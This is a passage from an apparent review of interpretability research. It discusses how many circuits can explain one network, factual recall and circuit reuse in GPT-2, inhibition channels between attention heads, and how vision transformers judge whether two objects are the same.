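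The method also has practical limits, because someone has to build a labelled dataset for each subtask, and the old and new networks must have the same architecture.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the tests researchers use to find circuits single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many combinations of simpler logical operations produce XOR, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

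The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where swapping a variable's value always had the predicted effect. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

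As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, though not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output.

These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, since adding a connection that has no effect to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

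### Alignments that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a different objection, which concerns methods that swap variables. These methods translate a layer's activations *h* into new coordinates with a reversible map φ, replace the coordinates *z* that supposedly hold the variable, and translate back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) \text{ with } z \text{ taken from another input}\big)$$

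Researchers usually restrict φ to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that each layer's activations can be set to produce any possible output. A flexible enough map can then act as a look-up table. It can identify the input from its activations, assign whatever value the algorithm requires, and translate the result into activations that lead to the required answer.

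They demonstrated the problem on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the models had learned the task.

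However, the flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend paying more attention to generalisation. They lean towards linear maps in this case, but say they can't justify this formally.

### Which objections apply to masks

Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't cover masks, because a mask can only select weights or neurons, not transform activations at will. In their experiments, the map most like a mask, which selects neurons without changing them, generally had the lowest scores. The proof also gives little reason to doubt the agreement between circuit probing and the swapping method on *a*² − *b*², because the linear maps used in the swapping method were not flexible enough to make *a* + *b* fit.

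Masks can learn a task even from random weights, so they need the random-network control. Cao, Sanh and Rush had reported in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* that a mask was more accurate than a small neural-network probe on pretrained models and less accurate on random ones. For *a*² + *b*, circuit probing's low accuracy on *a*² early in training serves as a similar control, because it means that the mask couldn't simply create the variable. For the flattened images, masks reached only about 35% on untrained networks, compared with 74% and 76% on the pretrained ones. In GPT-2, deleting random neurons controls for general damage but doesn't show whether a mask could have found the noun's number in an untrained model.

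Méloux and colleagues' objection applies more directly, since their 85 circuits are subnetworks. They counted every circuit that could perform the task alone, whereas circuit probing also checks whether the model fails without the circuit. That check rules out a circuit if the network has a complete backup elsewhere, but it doesn't rule out several overlapping circuits that all depend on the same essential neuron. Claims about exactly which neurons form a circuit are therefore weaker than claims about which variables a network computes. The evidence that the arithmetic network squares its inputs doesn't depend on the mask being unique, though an untested algorithm might also fit that evidence.

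One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to judge an explanation only by whether it helps people predict or control a network, without expecting it to be unique. Transplanting does well by this standard, because the subnetwork for *ab* changed how another network learned. The transplant's success is weaker evidence about how the original network worked, because the mask could have selected weights that together compute *ab* but that the original network used differently, and the transplant would have been just as useful.

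## 2023 to 2025: Circuits inside pretrained language models

Most of the networks in the masking experiments had learned a small task that researchers built for them. Jack Merullo, a doctoral student of Pavlick and Eickhoff, tried to work out how models trained only on ordinary text do simple things such as naming a capital city. A mechanism found this way might handle one kind of prompt and nothing else. If every task had its own mechanism, a full list would be no easier to understand than the model, and the model would resemble someone who had learned English from Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. Merullo's papers therefore also test whether mechanisms work on new inputs and other tasks.

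### From Poland to Warsaw

A language model normally converts its residual stream into a prediction only after the last layer. Since each layer just adds to the stream, a researcher can do the conversion earlier:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(E x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the stream after layer ℓ, *E* is the matrix that gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used this technique in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* to follow a prediction through the network.

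One prompt gave GPT-2 Medium the capital of Somalia as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. For the first half of the network's 24 layers, the top word was nonsense. By layer 15 it was "Poland", and at layer 19 it changed abruptly to "Warsaw" and stayed there. Merullo and colleagues interpret this as three stages: the model brings the country to the final position, applies a function that turns it into its capital, and then leaves the answer alone. On average, the same pattern appeared when models put verbs into the past tense or capitalised colour words. It also appeared in other models, up to BLOOM with 176 billion parameters. (The averages cover only questions that the models answered correctly.)

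The change to "Warsaw" came from the feed-forward network in layer 19, which adds a vector *o* to the stream. This vector might stand for Warsaw itself or for the relation between a country and its capital. To find out, the researchers saved *o* and ran the model on a prompt that just repeated the words "table mug free China". The model would normally have continued the pattern with "China". When they replaced the output of the last few feed-forward networks with the saved vector, the top word became "Beijing".

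A single vector from a question about Poland can make a language model name the capitals of other countries, but the right capital became the top word for only 21.3% of them. For about 37% of countries the vector had no real effect, and sometimes it led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Equivalent vectors for capitalising words and forming the past tense gave the right answer 53.5% and 7.8% of the time, respectively.

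A little algebra shows what such a vector can and can't do. Leaving out rescaling and the attention heads in the last layers, the scores after the addition are

$$E(x_{China} + o) = E x_{China} + E o$$

The last term is the same for every country, so it may raise the scores of all capitals, but it can't raise Beijing's above Warsaw's for China and do the opposite for Poland. That difference has to come from the country's vector, which must already give the country's own capital a higher score than the others. The feed-forward update therefore raises the scores of capitals in general, and the model's associations with the country determine which capital scores highest. This fits Merullo and colleagues' explanation for the failures, that GPT-2 had only weak associations between rarely mentioned countries and their capitals.

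The paper's title refers to word2vec, an older method of making word vectors, in which subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding "Poland" gives something close to "Warsaw". Such arithmetic tends to fail for relations that are not one-to-one, and the mechanism in GPT-2 had the same limit. The model named a country's official language correctly 71% of the time and a person's nationality 73% of the time, but the stage at which the country or person becomes the top word was missing, so it must have produced these answers another way. The results were also mostly negative for plurals, even though they are one-to-one. In GPT-J, the transfer worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses.

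*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests that vector arithmetic may give weak results because a model's vector for a word such as "boat" also contains information about its spelling and sound, which interferes with arithmetic on its meaning. According to the paper, the arithmetic works only in the part of the space that represents meaning, while another part supports similar arithmetic on surface features such as a word's first letter.

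The feed-forward mechanism also played little role when the prompt already contained the answer. If the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" became the top word without "Poland" coming first. In a test with colour words, removing 24 of BLOOM's feed-forward networks reduced accuracy by 17% when the model could copy the word unchanged, but by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalise the word. Merullo and colleagues conclude that feed-forward networks mainly retrieve what the model learned in pretraining, while attention heads copy from the prompt.

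### Warsaw against London

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have memorised. For example, they told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with every wrong capital, which made 62,992 prompts, and counted how often the models gave the memorised answer and how often the one in the prompt.

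The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more likely models were to give its real capital instead of a false one stated in the prompt. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital if it was a famous city such as Beijing. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory. The effects of country frequency and city fame suggest that models don't have a simple rule to follow the prompt or to ignore it.

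The researchers then looked for attention heads that favoured one answer. A head's direct contribution to the choice is

$$c_h = (e_{London} - e_{Warsaw}) \cdot o_h$$

where $o_h$ is the head's output and the two *e* vectors are the rows of *E* for the two cities. A positive value pushes the model towards London and a negative one towards Warsaw. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they picked out one "memory head" that consistently favoured the memorised answer and one "in-context head" that favoured the answer in the prompt, and multiplied each head's output by a constant.

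Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 had the largest effect. Answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. The frequency of the country and of the false capital also no longer affected the model's answers. Amplifying the memory head had a smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention heads may not be enough to make the model favour memorised answers, because feed-forward networks store much of the knowledge.

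A negative multiplier reverses the memory head's effect rather than switching it off, so the head makes the model less likely to answer with the real capital. The 86.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the head normally contributes. The result shows that changing this one head is a very effective way to steer the model, but not that the model uses the head to decide between memory and the prompt.

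The head is also less general than its name suggests. The words its weights promote most strongly are mainly geographical. On CounterFact, a dataset of varied facts, such as which company makes a product, the same multipliers reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the head deals with geography rather than with truth or memory in general.

The broader steps of recall may be more regular than the individual heads. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied models from GPT-2 Small to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on facts from diverse domains. They describe a sequence of steps that applies to prompts with no solved examples, one, or several.

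### Two tasks that need the same steps

In both studies, the researchers found a mechanism and then tried it in other settings. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), instead identified the circuits for two separate tasks and compared them.

They started with a circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 Small in 2022. It completes sentences such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to", where the next word should be "Matthew". This task is called indirect object identification, because Matthew is the indirect object of "gave". The other task gives the model a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. A solved example comes first to show that the answer should be a colour. Both tasks require the model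 to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it, although the sentences have little in common.

GPT-2 Small did poorly on the colour task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium. In the first task, it always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. In the colour task, it always answered with one of the three colours in the question but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

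To find the circuits they used path patching. In ordinary activation patching, the replacement also affects every later component, so the experimenter can't tell whether a head influenced the output directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates one connection, from a sender to a receiver. It needs two prompts with different answers, for instance one in which Robert gives the ring and one in which Matthew does, and four runs of the model:

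1. Run the first prompt and save all the activations.
2. Run the second prompt and save all the activations.
3. Run the second prompt again, but give the sender its activation from the first prompt. Hold the other heads at their saved values from the second prompt, and let only the receiver respond to the change.
4. Run the second prompt once more with the receiver's new activation in place, and measure how far the answer moves towards the first prompt's.

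The researchers started with the model's output as the receiver, to find the heads that affect the answer directly. They then made those heads the receivers and continued backwards. They could also patch into a head's queries or values separately. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each other position to determine where to attend, then retrieves a value vector from there. Patching into the queries shows what influences where a head attends, and patching into the values shows what influences the information it moves. The procedure traced only connections between heads, but it recomputed the feed-forward networks on every run, so some of these connections may pass through them.

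| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice | Largely the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
| Direct the copying | Inhibition heads steer attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy a word | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Largely the same heads copy "blue" |
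| Push down a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers the score of "Robert" | The same head has little effect |

Duplicate-token heads attend from a word to its earlier occurrence, and induction heads attend to whatever followed that occurrence. The circuits differ mainly in how a repetition guides the copying. With names, the model avoids copying the repeated word, whereas with colours it uses the repetition to find what to copy. When the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy on colours fell to 35%, close to chance. Stopping random heads in the same layers from attending to the question made no difference.

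### How much the circuits share

With only the most important 2% of heads at each stage included, the two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them (78%). Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads, would share about two. Of the other seven heads, the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head belong only to the circuit for names, and three content-gatherer heads belong only to the circuit for colours.

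Merullo and colleagues made rougher comparisons with two further tasks. In one, the model must give a plausible final year for a war that began in, say, 1732. Feed-forward networks do most of the numerical comparison in this task's circuit, and only 22% of the circuit's components also belong to the colour circuit. For the other task, which involves capital cities, the overlap with both original circuits was 25%, although four of the seven mover heads were the same. Not every pair of tasks, therefore, produces a high overlap.

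The researchers chose the colour task because they already knew it well and had noticed that it seemed to need the same strategy as the name task. The 78% is therefore evidence that GPT-2 can reuse a circuit when two tasks need similar steps, but it does not estimate how often this happens. The researchers also acknowledge that there is no settled way to decide which heads belong to a circuit, so the figure depends partly on the 2% threshold. Méloux and colleagues' finding that many different circuits can reproduce one behaviour is another reason to treat the exact figure with caution.

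The researchers also compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task in two larger models. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the heads that mattered most for names in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on colours, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a bigger network has more ways to produce the same result, so tasks can share a procedure without sharing heads. This would still help anyone trying to understand the model, but it is closer to Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks learned addition twice, in different places.

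Changing the prompts can also change the circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, who varied the name task and found that the model reused the circuit with additional connections. The 2026 paper concludes that researchers should not assume that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. It also compares two tasks with yes-or-no answers and notes that shared heads might be doing the same reasoning or just producing the same kind of answer. The overlap between the name and colour tasks is open to a similar doubt because both end by copying a word, though they also share most of the heads that detect repetition.

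### Repairing the colour circuit

In the colour task, the inhibition heads attended to all three colours, including the right one, and to the answer in the solved example, so their output did not help the mover heads select the right colour. Replacing the inhibition heads' activations increased the model's preference for the right answer by 1% to 3%.

If the inhibition heads do a general job, they should help with colours when they attend to the right places. To test this, the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and changed nothing else.

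| Heads that the researchers redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. But the researchers had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones, so the intervention did not really teach GPT-2 Medium to do the task. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so directing it to the two wrong colours almost automatically leaves the right one ahead.

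The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they work mainly through other heads. In the circuit for names, they stop the mover heads from attending to the wrong name. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour stayed high or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Although the mover heads themselves had not been altered, they responded to a signal about colours as they normally respond to one about names, as one would expect from a general mechanism for choosing among alternatives.

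Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 Medium doesn't do this by itself because the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the signal may not be complete when the inhibition heads use it. A transformer runs through its layers only once, in a fixed order. The researchers suggest that recurrent models, which can make a second pass, might not have this problem.

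### Channels between heads

Path patching can show that an inhibition head affects a mover head, but not what passes between them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) addressed this in *Talking Heads*, mainly in GPT-2 Small. The residual stream has 768 dimensions in this model. For two heads several layers apart to communicate, one has to write in directions that the other reads. An existing measure of this is the composition score:

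$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

The matrix $W_1$ determines what the earlier head writes, the matrix $W_2$ determines what the later head reads, and the double bars denote a matrix's overall size. The score is high if the later head reads much of what the earlier head writes. It was too noisy to be useful, and pairs of heads known to interact scored no higher than random pairs.

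The researchers' solution was to split each head's matrix into simple parts, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{i} s_i \, u_i \otimes v_i$$

Each part responds to one direction in the stream and writes along another, with a strength $s_i$. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 parts. When the researchers scored them separately, a single part often stood out. In one inhibition head, that part's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average. The other 63 parts had obscured this signal in the score for the whole head.

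Deleting just the most prominent part of an inhibition head usually weakened the inhibition by 7% to 14%. Keeping only the top part of each inhibition head preserved a little under half of the total effect, so the channels account for some of the inhibition but not all of it.

Because one part writes along a single line, the researchers could set its value by hand. At one end of the line, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a name's position rather than the name itself, somewhat like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of a piece of data.

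Other researchers had warned that changing a small part of the activations can seem to work for misleading reasons. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the contents of the channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences. On average, this removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name, but it made the model choose the other name in only 35% of cases, so other parts of the network must also influence the choice. They found similar channels carrying information about repeated words, but none leading into the keys of induction heads. A small Pythia model also had an inhibition head that worked mainly through a single part.

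### Why long lists cause errors

The channel's limited size may explain language models' known tendency to lose track of items in a list. In the researchers' Laundry List task, a prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. GPT-2 Small was right 64% of the time with three objects and did worse with longer lists. It was strongly biased towards the last object.

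With more than two objects, moving along one line made the mover head attend only to the first or last object. So the researchers combined the lines from three inhibition heads into a three-dimensional space, tried values throughout it and recorded which object the mover head attended to. Each position in the list had its own wedge-shaped region. As lists grew, the wedges became thinner, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up.

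The researchers raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects by setting the three values to the region for the right object. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. As with the colours, they had to know the position of the right answer. The experiment shows that the mover head can respond to more positions than the model normally selects, and that the space of these values runs out of room as lists get longer.

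Larger models have the same weakness, but it appears at higher object counts. Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters did well with up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the problem will persist in still larger models, and they leave open whether those models use a larger version of this mechanism or a different one. Their method is also hard to apply to many newer models, which encode word positions in ways, such as RoPE, that prevent a straightforward calculation of what a head's queries and keys depend on.

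This mechanism applies across subjects, unlike the memory head. In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attended to the items already named.

### Frequency in the training text

The vector that turned Poland into Warsaw worked for some countries and not others, and frequency was a possible reason. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined this for 24 factual relations, including a country's capital and the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they calculated one matrix *W* and one vector *b* to approximate everything the model does between reading the subject and giving the answer:

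$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here *s* is the model's vector for the subject, such as Miles Davis, and *o* is the final vector that leads to "trumpet". Adding a fixed vector, as in the earlier study, is the special case in which *W* leaves *s* unchanged. To test whether the approximation has a causal role, the researchers used it to calculate an edit to the Miles Davis vector meant to make the model say he plays the guitar. They call the success rate of such edits causality.

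Causality was higher for relations whose subjects and answers occurred together more often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the answers alone. In the two larger models, GPT-J and OLMo-7B, nearly all edits worked once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 to 2,000 times. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. These thresholds held whether a model reached them early or late in training.

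Some relations worked differently. Stars and their constellations occurred together only 21 times on average, and only 44% of the edits succeeded, yet OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time. The model can evidently answer without a single linear rule for the relation, but how it does so is unknown.

These are correlations, since the researchers did not change the training data. Countries and capitals may be easier to represent than stars and constellations for reasons besides frequency. But the relationship was consistent enough to estimate a term's frequency in the training text from measurements of the model. The researchers trained a program to do this using measurements from OLMo-7B, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a version that used only GPT-J's confidence and accuracy. Its estimates of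 how often two terms occurred together were barely better than a simple average.

### English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* (2024) tested whether models also reuse circuits across languages by comparing the circuits for two tasks in English and Chinese models. Multilingual models used the same circuit when both languages shared a syntactic process. When only one language needed a process, such as marking a word's grammatical form with an ending, the models used additional heads and feed-forward networks specific to that language.

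The paper also reports that an English model and a Chinese model, trained independently, use the same circuit for syntax the two languages share. The models have no components in common, so this can't be reuse. It suggests that separate networks learn similar procedures when their languages pose the same problem, much as GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium developed the same circuit for names.

### Is a reusable component like a symbolic operation?

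For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a symbolic rule applies to every expression of the right form, whatever its content. Of these mechanisms, the inhibition channel comes closest to that standard. It carries a position regardless of which word is there, the mover head responds to that position, and the same heads do this for names, laundry lists and ordinary prose. The mover heads are also fairly general, but one reacts too strongly to the word "brown", which a symbolic copying rule would treat like any other colour. This head promotes "brown" even when the word appears only in the solved example, which causes many of GPT-2 Medium's mistakes.

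The mechanisms for recalling facts are further from the standard. One vector or matrix can work for many countries, so it is more than a list of memorised answers. But whether it works for a given country depends on how often that country and its capital appeared together in the training data, as Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of a system that learns by association. They would probably reply that GPT-2 has learned a very good set of associations with a convenient geometry. But people also recall familiar capitals more easily than obscure ones, and nobody takes that as evidence that they lack the concept of a capital. Recalling a fact depends on having learned it, so factual recall is a poor test for pure rules.

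The failure on long lists is also weaker evidence against symbolic structure than it seems. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed people's trouble with deeply nested sentences to memory, and pointed out that pencil and paper help. The interventions on GPT-2 are a partial equivalent, because they show that the model has working mechanisms it fails to use well. But pencil and paper don't supply the answer, whereas the researchers chose which word the model should pick, and making that choice is most of the task. A symbolic program can also call an operation at any step, while GPT-2 Medium seems unable to use its inhibition heads on colours because they come too early in the network.

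The prompts also limit these conclusions. The researchers generated nearly all of them from templates, often with words chosen to be a single token, so that they could compare activations position by position. A circuit that works across such prompts may need additions when the wording varies, as it did in Nainani and colleagues' study. Each task also required only one retrieval or one choice, so none tested whether a model can pass the result of one operation to another, for instance by finding the country where someone was born and then that country's capital. Later experiments tested this in larger models.

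## 2023 to 2024: Same and different in vision models

The inhibition heads in GPT-2 came close to a symbolic operation because they used a word's position regardless of what the word was. Judging whether two objects are the same must likewise work regardless of what the objects are. Two red circles are the same, and so are two blue triangles or two shapes that nobody has seen before, so memorized examples can't cover every case. Matthew Ricci, a machine-learning researcher at Brown, said in Quanta Magazine (2021) that whether two things are the same is the simplest question you can ask about an image that doesn't depend on the image's features.

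People use this relation constantly. To count the plates on a table, for example, you have to recognise each one as another plate. Honeybees can learn the relation, and newborn ducklings can learn it from a single example. According to *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), relations also help people recognise objects, because a description of how an object's parts relate doesn't depend on its superficial features. If a network couldn't learn such a basic relation, that would be good evidence for Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of connectionism.

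### A template for every arrangement

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) found that convolutional networks had great difficulty with sameness. These networks detect small patterns in an image and combine them layer by layer. On a standard set of 23 visual puzzles, the networks learned many of the rules about position, such as whether shapes touch, but did worse on the rules about sameness. In the hardest puzzle, one shape has to be a mirror image of the other. People learned this rule from about six examples, while the best network was still close to chance after a million.

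Because the puzzles also differed in appearance, the researchers built a more controlled test from small squares of random black and white pixels. They used each image for two tasks: deciding whether two squares were identical, and whether they were side by side or one above the other. The networks learned the position task almost immediately at every image size. On the sameness task, more than half of the training runs never got above chance once images were wider than 60 pixels.

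Larger squares didn't cause this problem, even though there are about 560 trillion possible 7-by-7 squares and only 512 possible 3-by-3 ones, so the networks can't have been memorising the squares. A larger image increases the number of ways to arrange them. Two 4-by-4 squares can have about 2,700 offsets from each other in an image 30 pixels wide, and about 125,000 in one 180 pixels wide. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates", which subtract one region of the image from another and check whether anything is left. A template works for any pair of squares, but only at one offset. If this is right, the networks learned a comparison that generalised across objects but still depended on their relative positions.

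The difficulty almost disappeared when the researchers put each square in its own image and ran the two images through separate copies of the network. They concluded that the brain may solve these tasks through feedback processes such as attention, working memory and perceptual grouping, which joins features into objects. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, a shorter paper by Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), connects the explosion in the number of templates to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

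According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, other authors cited this work for the broader claim that feedforward networks, in which information passes from input to output only once, can't learn the relation. That claim is too strong, since the network that received the separated squares was also feedforward. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes a 2019 study in which pretrained convolutional networks scored above 95% on four of the puzzles, including the one with mirror images. However, they needed 400,000 training images, and the test images resembled those.

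### Sameness in unfamiliar kinds of image

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks could also recognise sameness in new kinds of image. It compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with a vision transformer (ViT). Each started with random weights, weights pretrained on ImageNet's category labels, or weights from CLIP's pretraining on pictures and captions.

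The researchers used four kinds of object: squiggles like those in the 2018 puzzles, handwritten characters, shapes with colours and textures, and photographs of real things. Two objects counted as the same only if every pixel matched. The researchers trained the networks on 6,400 images containing one kind of object, then tested them on unfamiliar objects of all four kinds.

Networks that started from random weights did no better than chance on squiggles, which confirms the earlier result. Pretrained networks did much better. The table shows the median accuracy of the CLIP-pretrained networks over five runs.

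| Objects in training | ViT, new objects of the same kind | ViT, average for other kinds | ResNet, new objects of the same kind | ResNet, average for other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 83.9% |
| Characters | 99.4% | 82.0% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Coloured shapes | 100% | 68.5% | 98.1% | 76.7% |
| Photographs | 100% | 72.6% | 97.3% | 67.6% |

A CLIP-pretrained transformer trained on squiggles performed best, though one of its five runs did substantially worse. Squiggles probably help because they have no colour or texture, so the network has to compare shapes. After training on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer called two objects "same" 89% of the time when they had the same colour and texture but different shapes. After training on the same shapes covered in grey, it made this mistake only 2% of the time. This fits Lovering and colleagues' account of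 fine-tuning, in which a network relies on an easy feature unless the training data include examples where that feature gives the wrong answer.

Comparing pixels can't explain all the success. The researchers also made realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table, where identical objects could differ in rotation and lighting. Without further training, the CLIP transformers typically got 80% to 90% of these right, while none of the other networks did consistently well.

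The transformer's criterion for sameness was looser than the researchers intended. When the "different" images contained an object and its mirror image, the squiggle-trained model's accuracy on photographs fell from 96.7% to 51.8%, because it classified nearly every pair as the same. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that it classifies two objects as the same whenever their representations are similar enough. Pretraining may also have made it less sensitive to reflections, since developers often add flipped copies of images to training data.

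These results show that a network doesn't need feedback to learn a fairly general same-different relation. A transformer may avoid the problem of templates because its attention heads can use the same weights to compare any two patches, wherever they are. But the design wasn't enough without pretraining, and it is still unclear which aspect of CLIP's pretraining helped. Its training images were numerous and unusually diverse, and some captions may have contained phrases such as "two of". Infants, by comparison, need fewer than ten examples to generalise the relation.

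### Comparing two comparisons

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of vision transformers to find out how they classify objects as the same or different. Each object in the images had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, giving 256 combinations. In the identity task, the network classified pairs of objects by whether they matched in both shape and colour.

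The other task, relational match-to-sample, used two pairs of objects. The right answer was "same" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. For example, two green stars and two red crosses would count as the same because the objects match within each pair. A network that solves this step by step has to work out the relation within each pair and then compare the two relations. Many animals that can do the identity task struggle with this one, as do children under six.

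The researchers placed each object exactly within one or four of the patches that the transformer receives, so they knew which vectors belonged to which object. This did some of the grouping for the network, as the separated squares did in 2018, especially when an object filled a single patch. But in the main model each object covered four patches, which the network had to group itself. And CLIP had succeeded in the earlier study without this alignment.

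### From looking within objects to comparing them

To see how information moved through the network, Lepori and colleagues measured where the attention from an object's patches went in each attention head, averaging over 1,000 images. They called a head local if most of this attention stayed within the object and global if most of it went elsewhere.

In the fine-tuned CLIP model, local heads dominated the first six layers and global heads the rest. On the identity task, attention within an object peaked in layer 3 (counting from 0), and attention to the other object peaked in layer 6. On the match-to-sample task, attention within objects again peaked first, followed by attention to the other object in the pair and then between the pairs, which is the order the task would suggest. The researchers call the early part the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage. They compare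 the sequence loosely to biological vision, where a first sweep through the visual cortex forms a representation of the image and feedback then supports reasoning about relations.

DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, also had both stages, though less distinctly. While the project was under way, Lepori told the Carney Institute that he wanted to know whether training a network with language would lead to a different algorithm. Evidently a network can develop the two-stage algorithm without language. A transformer trained from scratch showed no clear change from local to global attention.

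Attention patterns show where information could have moved, but not what it was or whether it affected the answer, so the researchers intervened on each stage.

### Swapping one object's colour

Distributed alignment search is a form of the swapping method that the Brown group had used on the arithmetic network, applied here to an object's colour and shape. Suppose an image contains an orange cross and a brown cross, so the right answer is "different". Changing the colour in the network's representation of the orange cross to brown, without changing the shape, should change the answer to "same".

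The new colour comes from another image, which might contain a brown star and something else. Let $h_{cross}$ be the network's vector for a patch of the orange cross and $h_{star}$ its vector for a patch of the brown star. The altered vector is

$$h' = R^\top\big[(1-m) \odot R\,h_{cross} + m \odot R\,h_{star}\big]$$

*R* rotates the vectors into new coordinates, and the binary mask *m* selects the coordinates that come from the star. $R^\top$ then rotates the result back. Training adjusts *R* and *m*, but not the network, so that such swaps produce the right answer. The rotation helps because a network may spread colour over many of the original coordinates.

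The swap succeeds only if colour has its own part of the vector. Copying everything from the star would leave the answer at "different", because the network would then be comparing a star with a cross. Copying the other image's overall answer would also give "different", since that was the answer for that image. The researchers did the same for shape and tested the swaps on new images.

With CLIP, swapping either colour or shape worked in the early layers on both tasks. From layer 5 on, the swaps did no better than chance, probably because the network had already used the information or moved it to other patches. As a control, the researchers took the colour or shape from the wrong object in the other image, and these swaps failed. Because *R* is a rotation, it also can't act as the kind of look-up table that Sutter and colleagues warned about.

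The representation is compositional in that it has separate parts for colour and shape, and these parts affect the network's answers. This fits the earlier evidence that CLIP's binding failures arise when it matches pictures with captions.

### How abstract is the comparison?

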